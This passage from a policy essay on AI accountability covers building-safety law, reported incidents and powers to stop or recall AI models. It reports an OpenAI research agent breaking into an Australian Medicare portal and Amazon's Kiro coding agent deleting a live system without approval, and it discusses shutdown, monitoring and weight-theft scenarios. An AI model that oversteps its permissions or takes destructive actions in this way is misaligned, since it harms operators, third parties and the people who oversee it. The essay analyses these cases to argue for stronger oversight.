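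Naming one company removes the dilemma. If everybody knows the bank must run the test, the bank will do so, because losing $10 million is worse than paying $2 million. This works without a penalty only if the bank has enough to lose. If most of the harm would fall on other people and the bank would lose only $1 million, it would not pay for the test even if it were the only company involved. The law would then have to add an expected penalty of more than $1 million.

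### The remedy in the Building Safety Act

The Building Safety Act 2022 names the responsible actors in this way. Its strictest rules cover blocks of flats in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. They work as follows:

1. The client, who commissions the work, appoints a principal designer and a principal contractor and takes reasonable steps to check that they are competent. The designer must plan and coordinate the design so that it meets the building regulations, and the contractor has the same duty for the construction.
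2. The Building Safety Regulator must approve the plans before construction starts. The client can't choose a private inspector instead, as clients could before.
3. The builders record changes to the plans, and need the regulator's approval before making major ones.
4. The regulator must issue a completion certificate before residents move in.
5. An "accountable person", usually the building's owner, then manages the risks of fire and structural failure. The principal accountable person also prepares a safety case report.

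A digital record called the "golden thread" stays with the building throughout, so the owner can find out what is in the walls and who chose it. At Grenfell, the client had replaced the zinc panels in the original design with the aluminium ones to save about £293,000. Under the new rules, the principal designer would have to address how such a change affects fire safety, rather than leave it to a report that might never come.

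It is too early to say how much safer the Act has made tall buildings, because disastrous fires are rare and the approval rules began only in October 2023. The rules have caused delays. In 2025 the regulator often took more than 30 weeks to approve plans for a new building, against a target of 12. The inquiry also found that responsibility within government was too fragmented, and recommended a single construction regulator that reports to one minister, as Housing Today explains.

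Under an AI version, one named person at Larch's developer could be responsible for the model and another at the bank for the payments software. The bank could use a shared record to see which tests the developer had run and with which tools. But a building has one client who can appoint everybody, while Larch may be used in thousands of products whose makers never deal with one another. The developer's record would have to reach all of them, and somebody would have to check each risky combination.

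### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows how information can fail to pass between organisations. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

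| Who did not know | Dates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| The Australian government | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Four weeks later, it emailed a Services Australia address meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the message on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began to check the claim on Monday. They confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, but the officials who coordinate the national response didn't learn of it for several more days.

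*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

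Nobody outside OpenAI could have classified this agent as dangerous, because they did not know it was running. Australia also had no dedicated AI safety law, though the government plans to introduce one in 2027. A 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's, if it covered such a breach, would have saved at least 26 days. It would not have shortened the longest delay, because the 72 hours begin only once the developer has reason to believe that something happened. To shorten that delay, OpenAI needed to monitor the agent while it worked. The government could have saved the last nine days by giving developers a single contact with staff on duty at weekends.

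The breach seems to have done little damage. If the agent had instead copied dangerous model weights to an outside server, a warning 83 days later would have been useless.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. An Associated Press report, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026), attributes the children's deaths to a US missile. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) counts 156 civilians killed, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

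US forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built on software from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. They struck an average of one target every 86 seconds, though staff may have reviewed many of the targets beforehand.

How the school became a target is less certain, because the public accounts come mainly from unnamed officials. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review cited a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on Palantir's technology. They also said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US had hit the school. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab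 school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the problem to an intelligence record that the military had not adequately updated after the site changed.

The three organisations involved have taken these public positions:

- The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November.
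- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).
- Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran inside Maven at the time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, if any. He added that the use did not break Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*.

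Palantir and Anthropic could both be right, and the school could still have been hit because nobody checked an old record. Software can process outdated data just as its maker intended. A model's developer may not be able to see how a military customer uses it, and an officer may approve a target without knowing that its record is out of date. If the reports are accurate, confirming that the site was still military should have been someone's job.

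Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers do not supply them. This suggests that militaries, as buyers, have a duty that developers cannot carry out alone.

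The US military made similar mistakes long before it used AI. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. But the Pentagon committed itself further to Maven before it had the Minab findings. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) notes that the Pentagon made the system a formal long-term programme in March, and that no rule requires an independent audit after grave harm to civilians.

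### When the nearest human takes the blame

Saying that a human makes the final decision can assign blame without preventing harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a badly designed automated system, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash was in this position, although she had also been negligent.

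*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) applies Elish's idea to an accident at Amazon in December 2025. The company had assigned its coding agent, Kiro, to fix a fault in a tool that tracks customers' cloud spending. The agent deleted the live system and rebuilt it without asking anyone, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed this to "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but only when human engineers made them.

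Whoever set the permissions could have narrowed them, so Medsker and Virmani go slightly too far when they say they think no human could have prevented the outage. But blaming the engineer does not explain why Amazon had left its agent out of the approval rule, and disciplining the engineer would not by itself close that gap.

Medsker and Virmani set three conditions for real human oversight. The person must know why the agent proposes an action, which data it used and whether anyone can undo the action. They must have time to consider it. The system must make the agent obey a refusal. A bank clerk who has half a second to approve Larch's payments meets none of these conditions, but the bank would blame the clerk first.

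Sometimes nobody takes the blame. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that separates a decision from anyone who could answer for it. When an airline cancels a flight, passengers complain to a gate attendant who has no power to change the airline's policy. The managers who wrote the policy never hear the complaint, so they don't learn from it. A safety certificate can have the same effect. Larch's developer could point to the auditor's approval, and the auditor could reply that it had followed the agreed procedure. Nobody would then have a reason to change the procedure, even if it was bad.

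### When more layers help

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding more guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. One reason is that each new guard might secretly help a thief. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 1% with 10 guards and almost 10% with 100. Guards may also work less hard when they expect others to stay alert, and managers may take more risks because they trust the backup. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, some managers had counted on a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed.

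In AI, outside testers can add to the risk of theft, and a developer that trusts its auditor may test less and release sooner.

Supporters of layered defences reply that several imperfect checks can still be much better than one good check. Suppose one checker would catch 90% of flaws alone, and adding a second makes both less careful. If their mistakes are independent, each checker's catch rate would have to fall from 90% to about 68% before the pair did no better than the single checker. At that rate, both would miss the same flaw about 10% of the time (0.32 × 0.32).

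The calculation assumes that checks are independent, but checkers who share methods or documents often make the same mistakes. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give medicines to children in an Australian hospital. The hospital's rules required two nurses to check more than 3,500 of the doses, but only about 1% of these received an independent second check. Usually the first nurse had already told the second what to expect, and such checks were no better at preventing errors than a single nurse. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked although no rule required it, perhaps because they had a real reason to look.

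Layers can also leave a gap if each one covers only its own part of the system. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) gives an example from lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but the bank has less information about one group. Several AI agents score the applicants, and each agent subtracts points for uncertainty. Every agent treats applicants with the same final score alike, so it passes its own fairness check. The group the bank has less information about still gets fewer loans. More checks of the same kind would not reveal this. Somebody has to compare the results for the two groups.

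The same paper cites a proof that it is extremely hard, in general, to work out whether a chain of decisions could lead to an outcome for which no individual is responsible. Companies therefore can't expect to find every gap by analysing their contracts and procedures, but they can rehearse particular failures. For example, Larch's developer and the bank could stage a false payment and see who notices it, whom that person tells and how long the message takes to arrive.

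A second layer is therefore most useful when it has its own evidence and a task that no other layer will do. For Larch, the developer could test the model, the bank could test its payment controls, and an outside team could attack the model and controls together. If the contract made the bank responsible for arranging that last test, neither the developer nor the auditor could assume that the other had done it.

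## Who can stop a system or correct a mistake in time

An outside team that attacks Larch and the bank's payment controls together may find a dangerous flaw, but its report can prevent harm only if somebody acts on it in time. People who favour developer responsibility expect the developer to stop its own model, while supporters of public control want an official who can order the developer to do so.

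Who can stop a system in time depends partly on how much time there is. Suppose Larch's weights fill one terabyte. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in a little over two hours. In that time somebody has to notice the theft, decide what to do and cut the connection. A regulator is unlikely to manage that, so the developer needs staff or software with standing permission to act. A public authority's power to stop a system is more useful against dangers that build up over days or months, and against a developer that knows about a danger and carries on.

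### Who can order a stop today

The European Commission has the clearest power to stop a system. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can accept binding commitments instead of a withdrawal. The article covers models on the market and does not mention training runs.

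| | Training | Internal use | Release and continued service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No express power | Unclear | Commission can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California and New York | No express power | No express power | Fines, but no express power to order a shutdown |
| US federal | No general power | Export controls can exclude foreign staff | Export controls, used in June 2026 |
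| UK | None specific to AI | None specific to AI | None specific to AI |
| China | No express power | Outside the 2023 measures | Authorities can suspend a public service |

California may go further and let state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. An expert panel recommended this power, and Governor Gavin Newsom released its recommendations on 18 November 2026, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, including during training. That bill covered only copies under the developer's control.

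In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to create a power to restrict or halt deployment and to strengthen safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee is right to treat these as separate problems, because an order to halt deployment cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The committee also warns that cheap open-weight models from China could become widely embedded in the British economy.

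A power over deployment would also not cover dangers that arise during development, and these may be growing. The AI Security Institute wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that it is highly uncertain how far this will go. Byrne published the passage with his transcript of the prime minister's evidence.

### How regulators ground aircraft

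In US aviation, the duty to stop unsafe aircraft from flying clearly belongs to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In an emergency, the FAA can ground a type of aircraft immediately, without holding a hearing first, and the companies affected can challenge the order afterwards. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day and let them fly again about three weeks later, once airlines had inspected them.

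The FAA had been much slower with the earlier MAX crashes. After the first, in October 2018, it warned pilots but left the aircraft flying, although it had the power to ground them. An internal analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still had not grounded the MAX when the second crash happened in March 2019. China grounded it the next day, the EU a day later, and the FAA the day after that.

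Other countries could act without the FAA's permission, which gave passengers some protection when the FAA hesitated. AI has little of this overlapping protection. If the Commission restricted Larch in Europe, the developer could keep using it at home, and an accident there could still harm Europeans.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

The US government has shown that it can take a frontier model offline quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, it disabled both models for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that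 Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

The order may have been a mistake. Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, and says other public models could find them without it. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. But the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders cannot judge whether the government had better evidence.

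The export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 may also have had a political motive. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government never explained the controls, which followed the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That sequence does not prove retaliation, and *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing national security concerns. Still, an official who can stop a company's main product without giving reasons can use that threat to win concessions on other matters.

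A shutdown also hurts customers. If hospitals and banks relied on Larch, shutting it down overnight could injure people. A regulator therefore needs milder options, such as cutting off a model's access to the internet or blocking one kind of request, and large deployers need a way to work without the model.

These dangers justify limiting the power, but not abolishing it. Suppose a two-week stop costs $100 million and would prevent a $50 billion disaster if the alarm were real. The stop is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 0.2%. For a year-long stop that costs $5 billion, the chance must exceed 10%. An official should therefore be able to order a short stop on weak evidence, but extending it should require stronger evidence, published reasons and the agreement of a court or independent panel. The order against Fable lasted about two and a half weeks, which might have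 been defensible if the government had explained it.

### What developers promise to stop

Sixteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is when a firm promise would be most valuable.

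A recent decision by Anthropic is the best case for trusting developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident forced the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

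The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and its rivals have not agreed to wait. But the estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six more weeks of security work could still matter a great deal if they prevented the theft of the delayed model.

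Amodei thinks a complete pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. This position is sensible for someone who doubts that one company's restraint is enough. Anthropic alone decided when its delay would start and can decide when it ends, and no US official could have ordered the same delay at a competitor simply because the competitor's security was poor.

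### When nobody can withdraw the model

Once a model's weights are openly released, nobody can effectively carry out the duty to correct it. Larch's developer could delete the download page and publish a safer version, but nobody would have to install it. A website that hosts the file could remove it, and a cloud company could refuse to run it, but neither could reach a copy on a private computer. Licence terms do little to help. CFG cites Meta's open-weight models, which the Chinese military allegedly used although the licence prohibited it. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they retrain it for harmless purposes.

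There is still a good case for open release. Researchers can examine a model without its developer's permission, and companies can adapt it and keep confidential data on their own machines. CFG cites GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, though it concedes that few studies have measured what open-weight models contribute to the economy. A hospital with its own copy of a model would also keep it if a dispute between the developer and a government led to an order like the one against Fable. This would protect users from a mistaken order, but it would also keep a justified order from shutting the model off.

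For most models these benefits probably outweigh the risk. The difficult cases are the few models that could help someone kill many people. CFG wants developers to release such models openly only when they have credible evidence that the risks are manageable. It points out that no common standard exists, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Developers have tried parts of this approach. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months and looked for misuse between releases. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it retrained one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an attacker might achieve. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for high capability. For open weights, this kind of retraining is more informative than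 a staged release, because it tests the model without the safeguards an attacker would remove.

### The rules for modified organisms

The EU already regulates genetically modified organisms, which can also copy themselves and spread after release. Its 2001 directive requires developers to reduce containment step by step, and to take each step only if the evidence from earlier ones supports it. Larch could follow a similar path.

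| Step | Modified crop | Possible equivalent for Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Contained use | Laboratory or greenhouse | Tests on isolated computers |
| Limited release | Field trial with a national authority's consent | Selected testers, through the developer's servers |
| Wider trial | More sites, with further consent | Public access through the developer's servers |
| General release | Sale, with consent for up to ten years at first | Weights that anyone can download |

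Before each release, the company must assess the risks to health and the environment. To sell the crop, it also needs a monitoring plan. If it learns of a new risk after approval, it must immediately take protective measures and inform the authorities, and a member state can provisionally ban the crop on its territory. The company is therefore still responsible for correcting mistakes after farmers have planted the seeds.

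The same could be true of open weights. Larch's developer could not recall every copy, but the law could require it to limit the damage by watching for misuse, warning the authorities, asking websites to remove the file and helping defenders prepare. Containment can also fail early. In 2004 US government scientists reported that pollen from trial fields of genetically modified grass in Oregon had fertilised other grass up to 21 km away.

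The EU's experience with modified crops also shows that step-by-step approval can lead to lost benefits. One company applied in 2001 to sell a modified maize for cultivation, and in 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. European farmers have since grown only one modified crop commercially. Under step-by-step approval, officials are supposed to decide from the evidence whether a product moves forward, even if opponents of the technology may welcome this outcome. A similar system for AI would need deadlines for officials as well as conditions for developers.

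### A disclosure that nobody could take back

Information can be as hard to recall as model weights once released. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms publicly, and have restricted access to the findings. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that they would move their own systems to newer, unaffected standards by mid-2027.

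If the companies had published their methods, they could not have taken them back. Anyone who had recorded encrypted messages might then have been able to read them, and replacing the cryptography later would not have made those messages secret again. But keeping the methods secret can also do irreversible harm, because if a third laboratory finds the same weaknesses, everything people send with the old cryptography in the meantime may be exposed. Two companies made such discoveries within months, so a third could too.

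No law clearly gave anyone authority over this choice. The companies say they worked in "close consultation on what to disclose and when" with the US government, which suggests a negotiation more than an order. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their statement. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries.

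Officials also described the danger inconsistently. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true if the danger is serious but not yet urgent, but a hospital deciding whether to replace its systems this month would still not know what to do.

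The companies were probably right to withhold the methods and tell a government, but the arrangement is a poor model for the next discovery. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may benefit from a weakness that others have not fixed. People everywhere rely on this cryptography, but the companies consulted one government, and Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the US. The chair of the Commons technology committee called for urgent regulation in response, according to Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026).

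The US procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws could be adapted for AI. When a federal agency discovers a flaw, officials from several departments weigh whether to disclose it or keep it for intelligence work. The procedure covers flaws that the government holds, and does not decide what a private company may publish. An AI version could include independent cryptographers and allied governments, and set a deadline for telling the public which systems to replace. Google's security researchers use a similar deadline for ordinary software flaws, normally giving the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes much longer, so the AI procedure would need a longer deadline.

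### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Regulators could use unannounced drills to test how quickly a developer can stop a system. An official would tell Larch's developer to stop a harmless test version, then measure how long it took to stop every copy, including those inside the company. If the developer needed two days, its promise to act quickly would offer little protection, as would a law that relied on that promise.

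Researchers could still study the order against Fable as a natural experiment. If records from Anthropic and other developers showed that attackers switched to other models in June while defenders lost a useful tool, that would count against stopping one model at a time. If attacks fell and most customers coped, the case for a power to stop models would be stronger, whatever the government's reasons for this order.

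Before releasing a model's weights openly, a developer could file a prediction with a regulator of what outsiders will get the model to do within six months. If developers did this for 20 models and outsiders went well beyond the prediction for only one, staged release would deserve more trust. If outsiders went well beyond it for ten, testing before release would be too unreliable for a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, and the developer of such a model should not release its weights.
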